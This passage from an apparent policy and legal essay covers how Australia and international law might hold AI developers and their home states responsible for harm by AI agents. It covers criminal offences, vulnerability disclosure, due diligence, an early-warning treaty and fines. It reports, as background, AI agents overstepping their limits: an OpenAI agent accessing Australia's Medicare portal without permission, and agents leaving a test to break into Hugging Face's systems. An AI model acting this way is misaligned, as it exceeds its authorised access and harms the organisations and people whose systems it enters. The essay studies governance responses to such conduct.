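Such an offence would fill a gap in the law. Australia's ordinary offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to someone who intends to access the data and knows they have no permission. OpenAI's staff apparently didn't intend that access, and a court can't convict an AI agent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". With such an offence, prosecutors would have to show only that the company's precautions were inadequate, not what anyone there intended.

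It is still unclear whether the Medicare break-in was a crime. The federal police told parliament they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported one, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI would have broken the planned laws. The new offence in those laws might not have covered the case either, since a court would have to decide whether copying some aggregate statistics and internal files was harmful enough to qualify.

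A separate parliamentary committee published its final report later in November, and one of its 46 recommendations would help with the reluctance to report. As Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains, regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. Without this protection, a company that feared prosecution for failing to prevent harm would have a strong reason to keep quiet. If Australia creates the offence, it should extend the protection to criminal trials, at least for companies that report on time. Prompt reporting should not protect a reckless company if investigators can prove the recklessness from other evidence.

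### What Australia can do to a company abroad

Australian officials can't demand to see a model at a company's office in San Francisco, so they have most power over a company that wants something from Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic both do, because each has agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from large data centres planned in Australia, which are awaiting clearance. OpenAI (2025) also launched OpenAI for Australia, a national programme that it said would support local AI infrastructure and train workers.

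The government could attach conditions to these projects. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee wanted Australia's security agencies to get early access to new models from any company that trains models in the country. In its final report, the committee suggested that companies training elsewhere could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

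That depends on how much access the other institutes have. Britain's has a strong reputation, but it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A British parliamentary committee now wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and stop releases. But if the training took place in Texas, the regulator could only threaten the company's business in Britain.

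Government contracts are a simpler tool. A ministry that buys a chatbot for its staff can require the developer to report any break-in by its agents within 24 hours, including break-ins at other agencies. If the developer fails to report one, the ministry can sue for breach of contract without having to show that a new statute applies. But this works only on developers that sell to the government.

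Criminal law reaches further in principle, because international law generally lets a state prosecute acts that someone begins abroad and that cause harm on its territory. But Australia would need to get the defendant into court. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and the United States has no offence of failing to prevent an AI model's misconduct. Australia could more easily fine a company that has money or property in Australia. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks developers are too rich for fines to work, and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

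The biggest practical limit is that companies can leave. If Australia is worth $500 million a year to a developer, the developer will leave once Australian rules cost it more than that. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* points out that threatening to imprison executives could discourage the data-centre investment that Albanese wants. Ministers who have announced such investments may also be slow to punish the investors.

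Countries could reduce this problem by acting together. In September, Australia joined more than 20 other countries, including Singapore, in calling for control of frontier models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). If 20 countries, each worth $500 million a year to a developer, adopted the same rules, the developer would lose $10 billion a year by leaving all of them.

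Even a complete ban would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, because the agent needed only an internet connection to reach the server, not an Australian licence, customer or data centre. A developer with no interest in the Australian market could do the same, and Australia would have little to threaten it with. Australia can use access to its market to influence companies that want to sell there, but it also has to repair its own systems and ask for help from the governments of the countries where developers work.

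### Whom to warn first

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into hospitals, power stations and banks in every country. The developer can't tell everyone at once without also telling criminals. If each organisation it tells has an independent 1% chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for ten organisations, 39% for fifty and 85% for 190 governments.

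This is a good reason to start with whoever can remove the danger for everyone, usually the firms that make the vulnerable software. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview partly followed this approach. Two of its partners, Apple and Cisco, make products that people use all over the world. Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 of the weaknesses fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser. Firefox users in Nairobi could install the same fixes as users in New York.

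Choosing JPMorgan Chase, another partner, is harder to justify on this ground. A bank that uses the model to repair its own systems mainly protects itself and its customers, while a bank in Kenya faces the same criminals without that help. Anthropic could say that the collapse of such a large American bank would hurt people in many countries. That is a fair reason, but it also applies to large banks elsewhere. Outsiders should be able to examine this reason, and they can't do that unless the developer publishes how it picks its partners.

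Warning software makers also does little for systems that a government built for itself or has stopped updating. The Medicare portal was an ageing system, so a large software firm checking its current products might not have found the weakness. Countries with many such systems have a claim to some help in testing them, though not necessarily to access to the model. The developer or a trusted institute could run the tests and give the ministry the results.

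Australian security officials didn't think every agency needed the best models, according to an official advisory described in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This is sensible, because an agency that can't install the patches it already has would gain little from finding more weaknesses. But the officials also warned that frontier AI was cutting the time between discovering a weakness and using it in attacks from days to hours.

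Once a repair is out, criminals can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. If they need only ten hours, a country that hears about the repair a day after its neighbours may hear too late. A developer may tell a small group about the flaw while the repair is under way, but it should warn every government at the same time when the software maker publishes the repair.

A developer may also have to warn some governments before a fix exists, because their hospitals need time to disconnect. It should first warn the governments that need the most time, if they can keep the secret. A country that can reach all its hospitals within an hour can wait longer than one that has to telephone hundreds of rural clinics. Warning allied governments first would leave patients in other countries in danger because of their government's foreign policy.

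Some governments would use the information to attack others, so a developer shouldn't give them the model or an early description of the weakness. But patients in those countries have done nothing wrong and should get the repair when everyone else does. Unlike the model, the repair does not give their government a new tool for breaking into computers.

The developer's own government will often hear about a software weakness first, and it may prefer to leave it unfixed so its spies can use it. The developer should therefore tell the software maker at the same time as the government, because a weakness is harder to keep open once the people who can fix it know about it.

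### When the home government forbids a warning

Suppose the home government forbids the developer to share any details of the weakness with foreigners, and the Kenyan health ministry needs some of those details to protect its hospitals. Governments already restrict exports of AI technology. The Australian committee heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions abroad, even in closely allied countries, can affect Australia's access to advanced models and hardware.

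A government can have good reasons to stop a company from exporting a model that can break into hospital computer systems, but stopping the company from telling a hospital to disconnect its records system is much harder to justify. States have recognised this difference in the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than 40 countries coordinate their export controls. Since 2017, it has exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from some of its controls on hacking technology. The developer should therefore start by finding out exactly what the order forbids, and ask for permission to send a short warning without the technical details.

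If the government refuses, some people would say the developer should obey, because its first loyalty is to its home democracy. That country's courts protect the company, its taxpayers paid for much of the earlier research, and its voters can remove the ministers who gave the order. Nobody elected the company's executives to conduct foreign policy. They also may not know why the government wants silence. It might be watching a spy who is using the same weakness, and a warning could scare him off.

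These are reasons to take the order seriously, but they don't show that the Kenyan patients have lost their claim. Loyalty usually gives people extra duties to those close to them without cancelling their duties to everyone else. A doctor may stay up all night with her own sick child, but she may not dump the child's infected bedding in a neighbour's garden. American voters also cannot approve a risk on behalf of Kenyans.

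The philosopher Robert Goodin's (1988) explanation of special duties to fellow citizens supports this reply. He compared these duties to a lifeguard's. Every swimmer's life matters equally, but rescues go better if each lifeguard is responsible for particular swimmers. In the same way, states divide up the work of protecting people. An American government that looks after Americans first is doing its share of that work. If it stops a warning from reaching the Kenyan ministry, it prevents Kenya's government from protecting Kenyans.

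Loyalty to democracy doesn't always mean favouring the home country. Australia is a democracy and an American ally, so a developer that cares about democratic government has a reason to warn the Australian government as well as the American one. A developer that always puts its home country first gives other countries a reason to stop relying on it. The Australian committee recommended building up the country's own AI capability, partly by adapting models whose weights are public.

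The loyalty argument is strongest when the government asks for a short delay and gives a reason that independent judges or legislators can check. The developer should normally agree to delay its warning to Kenya by a few days so the government can catch a spy, if nobody is likely to attack the hospitals in the meantime. It should put the danger to patients in writing and press the government to give the warning, since the home state has its own duties to other countries.

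Even under an order not to discuss a weakness, the developer can keep the model from doing further harm, because the order doesn't require anyone to release the model that exploits it. If the developer can't warn the people a release would endanger, it has a stronger reason not to release the model. If the Kenyan ministry asks whether its hospitals are safe, the developer can decline to answer, but it must not say that they are.

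That won't be enough if criminals already have the model. Breaking the order could then be right if an attack on the Kenyan hospitals is likely within days, a warning would probably save lives, and the government has refused every lawful request to send one. The executives would have to be very sure of their facts and accept the legal consequences themselves, instead of leaving a junior employee to send the message. They should also reveal as little as they can. A message telling the hospitals to disconnect their records systems tonight could save the patients without explaining how the attack works.

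## What a developer's home state owes other states

Suppose criminals used the break-in model to shut down a Kenyan hospital, and the model's American developer had never warned anybody. Kenya could prosecute or sue the company under national law, though doing so from abroad would be difficult. It would have hardly any claim against the company under international law, which states make mainly for one another. Human-rights law wouldn't help, because it binds only states, and the UN Guiding Principles don't change this (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*).

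Kenya would therefore turn to the company's home state, the United States. Kenya could argue that what the company did counts as an act of the United States, or that the United States did too little to control the company.

### When a company's act is the state's act

In international law, attribution means treating somebody's conduct as a state's. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a UN body of lawyers who write down international law and propose additions to it. Courts treat many of its articles as law that binds every state, although the articles are not a treaty.

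The conduct of every public body counts as the state's, including that of regional governments. If California's Office of Emergency Services received a report that Kenyan hospitals were in danger and did nothing, its failure would be a failure of the United States. A private company's conduct normally counts only in three situations:

- The law gives the company some governmental authority, and the company is using it at the time. A firm that runs a prison for the state is an example.
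- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later acknowledges the company's conduct and adopts it as its own.

A purely commercial developer fits none of these. Permission to do business, tax breaks and subsidies don't give a company governmental authority, and even state ownership isn't enough by itself. On the public facts, the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal was an act of OpenAI, not of the United States.

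The test for control is strict. In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled on US support for the *contras*, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. It held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the rebels' abuses in general, because nobody had shown that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, overall control, for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to use that test to decide when a state is responsible. So a defence ministry could pay for most of a developer's research without becoming responsible for everything the developer does.

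A defence contract matters when the ministry decides what happens:

| What happens | Does it count as the state's act? |
|---|---|
| The developer sells the ministry a model. In one of the developer's own training runs, an agent breaks into a foreign hospital. | No, because the ministry neither ordered nor controlled the run |
| The ministry tells the developer to break into a foreign network, and it does so. | Yes |
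| During that operation, the agent also breaks into a hospital the ministry never mentioned. | Only if the state controlled that part of the operation |
| A statute authorises the developer to carry out cyber operations for the state. Its agent exceeds its orders in one of them. | Yes, even though it exceeded them |
| Soldiers operate the model themselves. | Yes, because the army is part of the state |

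The hospital that nobody mentioned is the difficult case. If the company has governmental authority, its conduct counts as the state's even when it disobeys instructions. If it is an ordinary contractor, its conduct may not count once it escapes the state's control. A government could exploit this by hiring a contractor with an unpredictable model and blaming the model for whatever went wrong. Kenya could reply that a ministry that sends such a model into foreign networks is itself careless, regardless of who employs the engineers.

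The state can also become responsible for an act after it happens. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ held that the seizure was not at first an act of the Iranian state, but that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state after Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities kept it going. Similarly, a government that announced it was keeping military plans stolen by a developer's agent might make the theft its own act. Merely failing to punish the developer would not have that effect.

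### The duty to control private activity

Iran's failure in the first days is the kind most relevant to commercial developers. A state that lets private people do harm can break international law through its own failure to act. Due diligence is the duty to make reasonable efforts to stop activities under a state's jurisdiction from seriously harming other states.

The duty's most famous case is about a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes drifted down the Columbia valley into the United States and damaged crops and trees. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal declared that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's emissions. But the United States had two advantages that Kenya might lack: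 Canada had agreed to the arbitration and to pay for earlier damage, and everyone knew where the fumes came from.

The *Corfu Channel* case is closer to the hospital case because it concerned a failure to warn. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, but warned nobody. According to the court, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

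Both rulings concerned harm that had already happened. In 2001, the commission also completed a separate set of articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, which apply even if the activity is lawful. The home state must require the operator to get permission, and must base its decision on an assessment of the risk. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the home state must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. They aren't a treaty either, though parts of them reflect existing law.

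The articles apply only to harm through an activity's "physical consequences", which makes them hard to apply to AI. A patient who dies because criminals switched off her ventilator has suffered physical harm, but the attack reached her through software, and the commission was thinking of things like polluted rivers and exploding factories. Kenya would have a good argument that the articles' purpose covers her death, but it could not be sure of winning.

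The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change goes furthest on states' duty to regulate private companies. The court unanimously found that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state may breach this duty by failing to limit private companies' emissions through laws and regulations. The opinion isn't binding, but other courts will take it seriously. It also covers harm that many states contribute to, and many states might similarly contribute to a catastrophe caused by competing AI developers.

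The court could, however, rely on decades of climate treaties and on reports whose conclusions governments had approved line by line. There is no comparable agreement about frontier models, so the opinion is more useful for establishing the general rule than for deciding what that rule requires for AI.

### What reasonable efforts include

A state that licenses developers, inspects them and punishes violations may have met its duty of due diligence even if an agent escapes through a flaw nobody could have found. If the state has no rules and ignores warnings, the same escape could put it in breach.

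A home state can't be expected to stop a danger it had no reason to suspect. Courts may infer that a state knew, as the ICJ did with Albania, although the court refused to infer knowledge merely from a state's control of its territory. A home state that has received an incident report knows about the danger. It is harder to say what the state ought to know if its laws don't require developers to tell it anything. Ignorance of the general risks is becoming a weaker excuse, though. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on safety and the risks of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

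The duty also depends on what a state can do. The United States has courts, technical agencies and several of the leading developers on its territory, so a court should expect more of it than of a poor country where a start-up has rented some servers. But a state's unwillingness to act doesn't reduce its duty. Under the commission's articles on responsibility, a state can't use its own law to justify failing in its international obligations, so the American government couldn't excuse itself by arguing that Congress had never given it power over developers.

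The duty doesn't apply to trivial harm, and it requires greater efforts against graver dangers. If an agent downloads a few more public statistics than it should, the harm is probably too small to trigger the duty. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone fits the commission's description of a low probability of disaster, if the estimate has some basis.

The precautionary principle is also relevant to a home state's duties. In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence. According to Druzin and colleagues, the chamber said that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even where scientific evidence is insufficient.

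Notice and consultation are the hardest duties to apply to AI. The commission gives other states six months to reply, which suits a reactor that takes ten years to build. A developer that released a model every three months would have two more ready by the time replies about the first were due. The home state would also have more countries to notify, since a chemical plant usually endangers one or two neighbours, while the break-in model endangers every country with hospitals. The home state could solve much of this by notifying others about a class of models and the conditions for release, and sending separate warnings only about unusual dangers. Consultation lets the other states give their views but doesn't let them veto a release.

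A state can break these procedural duties even if nobody gets hurt. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had breached a treaty by authorising mills on a shared river without first giving Argentina the required notice, although Argentina failed to prove that the mills had unlawfully polluted the river. By contrast, under the commission's articles on responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent a particular event only if the event occurs. A clear right to notice would therefore serve Kenya better than a general right to have the United States prevent attacks.

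### Due diligence in cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether this duty covers cyber operations. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts involving computers. France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, consider due diligence a legal obligation in cyberspace. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have questioned this, and Britain has argued that states' decision to call the norm voluntary suggests it is not already law.

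Supporters of the obligation can answer that *Corfu Channel* stated a general rule, and that general rules apply to new technology unless states exclude it. Mines laid by remote control, for example, needed no separate treaty to count as mines. The sceptics point out that governments can see a ship laying mines much more easily than hostile traffic crossing a server. That is a good objection to making states monitor every network, but a much weaker one when a state already knows that an agent on its territory is attacking a foreign hospital and could have it switched off.

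The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a similar position. Most of the experts thought that a state must act against seriously harmful operations from its territory once it knows of them, but doubted that it has a general duty to prevent them beforehand. The duty to act would help Kenya during an attack, but it would not oblige the United States to test models before release, when most of the useful precautions are possible.

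The UN norm's wording also fits AI agents badly, because it refers to internationally wrongful acts, which only states and international organisations can commit. An accidental break-in by a company's agent is not such an act. The *Tallinn Manual* avoids this problem because its test is whether the operation would have been wrongful if the territorial state had carried it out.

### Whether states must already regulate AI

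Druzin and colleagues claim much more than that a state must stop a known attack. They argue that existing law already obliges every state to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. Their argument comes to this:

1. Under a general principle of international law, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible harm.
2. This precautionary principle covers dangerous technologies as well as damage to the environment.
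3. AI may threaten human survival, though experts disagree about whether it does.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats that cross borders.
5. So states must take precautions against the danger from AI by regulating it.

The first premise is reasonably secure within environmental law. Treaties on the climate, the sea and biodiversity all contain some version of the principle. Whether it binds states without a treaty is less certain. Druzin and colleagues cite the deep-sea mining opinion, which refers only to a "trend" in that direction, and a 2006 World Trade Organization (WTO) panel's observation that no international court had authoritatively recognised such a rule.

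The second premise's extension of the precautionary principle to AI is the weakest step. The argument for it is that precaution has spread to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology, and that the declarations which made it famous put human beings at the centre. If states protect a river for the sake of the people who drink from it, they have reason to protect those people from a machine that might kill them, but this doesn't show that states have extended the principle to AI. Arie Trouwborst, an authority on the principle, concluded in 2007 that its reach in general international law was "restricted to the environment". The WTO's food-safety agreement lets governments act provisionally on incomplete evidence but doesn't require them to. The European Union's courts have gone further and required action to protect health, but they apply EU law, which doesn't bind the United States or China.

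The precautionary principle may permit states to regulate or oblige them to, depending on how it is read. The jurist James Crawford took it to mean that precautionary regulation is justified while a risk remains uncertain. On that reading, the principle would help Australia defend strict AI rules against a complaint under a trade agreement, but it wouldn't oblige the United States to adopt any. Antônio Cançado Trindade, a judge at the ICJ, thought it could impose a duty to act. The argument by Druzin and colleagues depends on his reading, but the sources they collect support it mainly for the environment and public health.

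The third premise raises the question of how much uncertainty is enough. In the climate negotiations of 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said that small island states couldn't wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." Waiting for proof could also be deadly with AI. But by 1991 scientists had measured the rise in carbon dioxide and understood how it traps heat. Even the precautionary principle requires some evidence of a threat.

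Druzin and colleagues relied largely on expert warnings and on arguments about how a very capable system might behave. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can leave a test and break into an outside company's systems without anyone telling them to. That is more than a plausible indication that developers can lose control of agents in ways that harm people abroad. The attack is weaker evidence that AI could end humanity, since those agents were nowhere near doing so. The paper's argument therefore makes a stronger case for regulating agents that can attack computers than for regulating AI because it might cause extinction.

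Opponents also object that regulation would sacrifice assured benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that the 1992 Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", which means that states should choose the cheapest way to reduce a danger but need not prove that its expected harm exceeds the benefits of the activity. They add that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether a given rule, such as a ban on training, would be cost-effective.

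The right to life gives the argument a firmer basis in treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee said in a 2019 general comment that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and can violate the right even if nobody dies. But general comments aren't binding, and the committee's decisions have been cautious. Druzin and colleagues cite a case that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, in which the committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The committee found in 2022 that Australia had violated other rights, but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to act.

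Their European cases concern dangers that were better known than extinction by AI. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of such an explosion. The European Court of Human Rights rightly held Turkey responsible. In a case about one man's threat to a particular family, the court required a "real and immediate risk" that the authorities knew or ought to have known about. The court has been more willing to require general safety rules for dangerous activities. That approach suits AI better, but governments already understood what those activities could do.

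Another obstacle is that the people harmed may live outside the developer's home state. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 Inter-American Court opinion that held states responsible for significant environmental damage to people abroad, which they think "clearly" applies to AI. But the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and it has long denied that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights applies outside its territory. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal bring climate claims against more than thirty other countries because they were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The Kenyan patient would face the same objection if she relied on her right to life against the American government.

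Even if all the premises held, the conclusion would leave open most of what regulation must contain. Druzin and colleagues mention licensing, supervision and security rules, but accept that states may choose their own means. Like Häggström, they would put the burden of proof on developers, but in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ refused to shift that burden on grounds of precaution. Existing law does support a narrower duty to share information about risks. In 2001, the law of the sea tribunal ordered Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks from a British nuclear fuel plant, reasoning that prudence required them to cooperate even though Ireland hadn't proved that the danger was urgent. Sharing what is known about a risk burdens a state much less than banning the activity, and it is what Kenya most needs.

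### A nuclear treaty and its missing counterpart

Within months of the explosion at Chernobyl, states had a treaty that required them to share information about nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the explosion on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station discovered the radiation there. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October.

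The convention covers accidents at reactors and other civil facilities, including privately run ones, that could send a significant amount of radiation into another country. The home state must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must say what happened, when and where, and then supply details such as the probable cause and the expected spread of radiation. It must also answer requests for more information and keep a contact point available at all times. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would.

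No AI agreement imposes a similar duty:

| | Legal force | What a home state must do if an AI incident endangers others |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binds states that ratify it | Nothing specific; it must manage risks to human rights and cooperate with other parties |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | A political arrangement | The two governments can use it to contact each other |
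| Call by Finland, Norway and others, September 2026 | None | Nothing, though its signatories want shared reporting of serious incidents |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty of the three. Its parties can either apply its principles directly to private companies or address the companies' risks by other measures. They must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The convention encourages them to exchange information but sets no deadline for warning another state about an escaped agent. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it, so the country isn't bound to carry it out.

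The American government announced the incident channel on 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the two sides also agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", with another exchange due by November. A channel between the two countries with the most advanced developers could stop one from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But an announcement like this ordinarily creates no legal duty to use the channel. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1971 by signing an agreement to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. The channel also wouldn't help a third country such as Kenya unless the United States or China passed the warning on.

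Kenya's president did sign the third text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories ask companies to accept pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Australia used the Medicare break-in to justify joining.

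None of this binds the signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call neither sets up an agency nor defines its thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The call doesn't ask anyone to slow down either. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, according to enikos.gr's *AI*. But he wants to leave the form open so that nobody rejects the idea simply because it involves the UN. That flexibility is sensible because without the home states of the leading developers, such a body would have few frontier models to inspect.

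Governments could agree on early warning without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A treaty modeled on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident could require a home state to notify other states when a model under its jurisdiction has entered their computer systems without permission, or is likely to. Unlike the nuclear convention, it would also have to oblige each party to make developers report such incidents to their home government, quickly enough for the warning to be useful abroad. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's radiation without Moscow's help, but a ministry may never notice an AI agent on its servers, and the home state may not know either unless the developer tells it.

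Tran suggests that sudden dangers to critical infrastructure may give rival countries a brief opportunity to cooperate, because every government can see the harm that acting alone would cause. Chernobyl created such an opportunity during the Cold War. Under the treaty that followed, each country could still run its own reactors and only had to warn the others when something went wrong.

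## How the duties can be enforced

Enforcing a duty requires someone who can detect a breach, someone with standing (the legal right to act on it), and a sanction large enough to deter breaches. Suppose the developer in the hospital case skips a test that its own safety framework requires. An engineer knows, but she can't punish the company. The state's attorney general could, but he hasn't heard about it. Even if she told him, the largest fine he could ask for might be less than the test would have cost. Similarly, a treaty on early warning would do little for Kenya if nobody noticed when an American developer withheld a warning.

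### Whether an unenforceable duty is a duty

If a developer skips a test it has a duty to run, a newspaper can criticise it by reporting the fact. The company may lose customers, but it can ignore the story. A court can enforce the duty by fining the company or ordering it to run the test, because the company has to comply whether or not it admits doing wrong. If the FTC chose not to act, a company that broke the White House Accord might face only criticism.

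The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought that people have a legal duty only if they are liable to suffer for breaking it. H. L. A. Hart objected that a man can have a duty to report for military service even if he has fled the country or bribed the police, so that nobody will ever punish him. The law of debt supports Hart. In England, a lender who waits too long can no longer win in court, but the borrower still owes the money and can't reclaim it if he pays.

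So a developer can owe the Kenyan patient a warning even if no court would order it to give one. She can demand the warning, and if it never comes, the developer owes her an explanation and an apology. But she would be unwise to rely on a duty that nobody enforces. Unenforced duties also put conscientious companies at a disadvantage. A developer that spends $20 million on safeguards has that much less to compete with than rivals that save the money and go unpunished.

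### How large a fine has to be

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if it gains more from the breach than it expects to lose. The expected fine is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine.

Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $40 billion, would save $20 million by breaching a duty, and has a 25% chance of being caught by a regulator. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or $300 million in expectation, which gives the company a strong reason to obey. A $1 million fine would be only $250,000 in expectation, which gives it almost none. Even certain detection wouldn't help much with the smaller fine, because $1 million is far less than the company saves. With the larger fine, even a 2% chance of detection would be enough, because the expected fine would be $24 million.

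The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's transparency rules, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act sets the same ceiling for developers of general-purpose models that fail in their duties. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

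Congress is considering daily fines. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July, days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would make large developers keep the ability to shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. For the developer with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum penalties compare as follows:

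| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Cost to the developer | Expected cost at a 25% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | $300 million |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $250,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million for the first | $250,000 |
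| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed), ordinary violation | $2 million a day | $60 million for 30 days | $15 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed), defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | $600 million for 30 days | $150 million, though defiance would be hard to hide |

Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If the European Commission imposed a tenth of it, the expected fine would be $30 million. That would still deter a company from skipping safeguards that cost $20 million, but not from a premature release that earned it $50 million. The expected fine also depends on the regulator's chance of winning the case. If regulators could prove only half of the breaches they found, every figure in the last column would halve.

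California's fine grows with the number of violations the state can prove. At a 25% chance of detection, the developer would need to expect fines for 80 violations if caught before the $20 million safeguards became worth buying.

Even a fine of $20 million a day may not be enough to make a company obey an emergency order. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so if defying the order protected a fifth of that, the revenue would exceed the fine. The department could then ask the attorney general to go to court, and executives who defied a judge would risk being held in contempt.

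A fine can also hurt a company by making its breach official, since customers and investors may take a regulator's finding more seriously than a critic's complaint. This makes the weaker laws somewhat more effective, but a legislature that expected bad publicity to be the main deterrent wouldn't need to set a fine. It would do better to base the maximum fine on turnover, as the EU does, because a fixed amount matters less as a company grows.

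### Finding out

Nobody knows how likely detection is. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Regulators can look for breaches if they have the staff. The EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and the Commission may interview the companies' employees, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself. California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according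 to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

From January 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor who reads the test records can discover a skipped test that no victim would notice. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, she has a reason not to look too hard. A harsh report may lose her the client, which would be hard to replace because so few companies train frontier models.

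An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict of interest matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) compared that system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, were paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Illinois could likewise charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself. Judging a frontier model is harder than measuring pollution, so the state would also have to find auditors able to do it.

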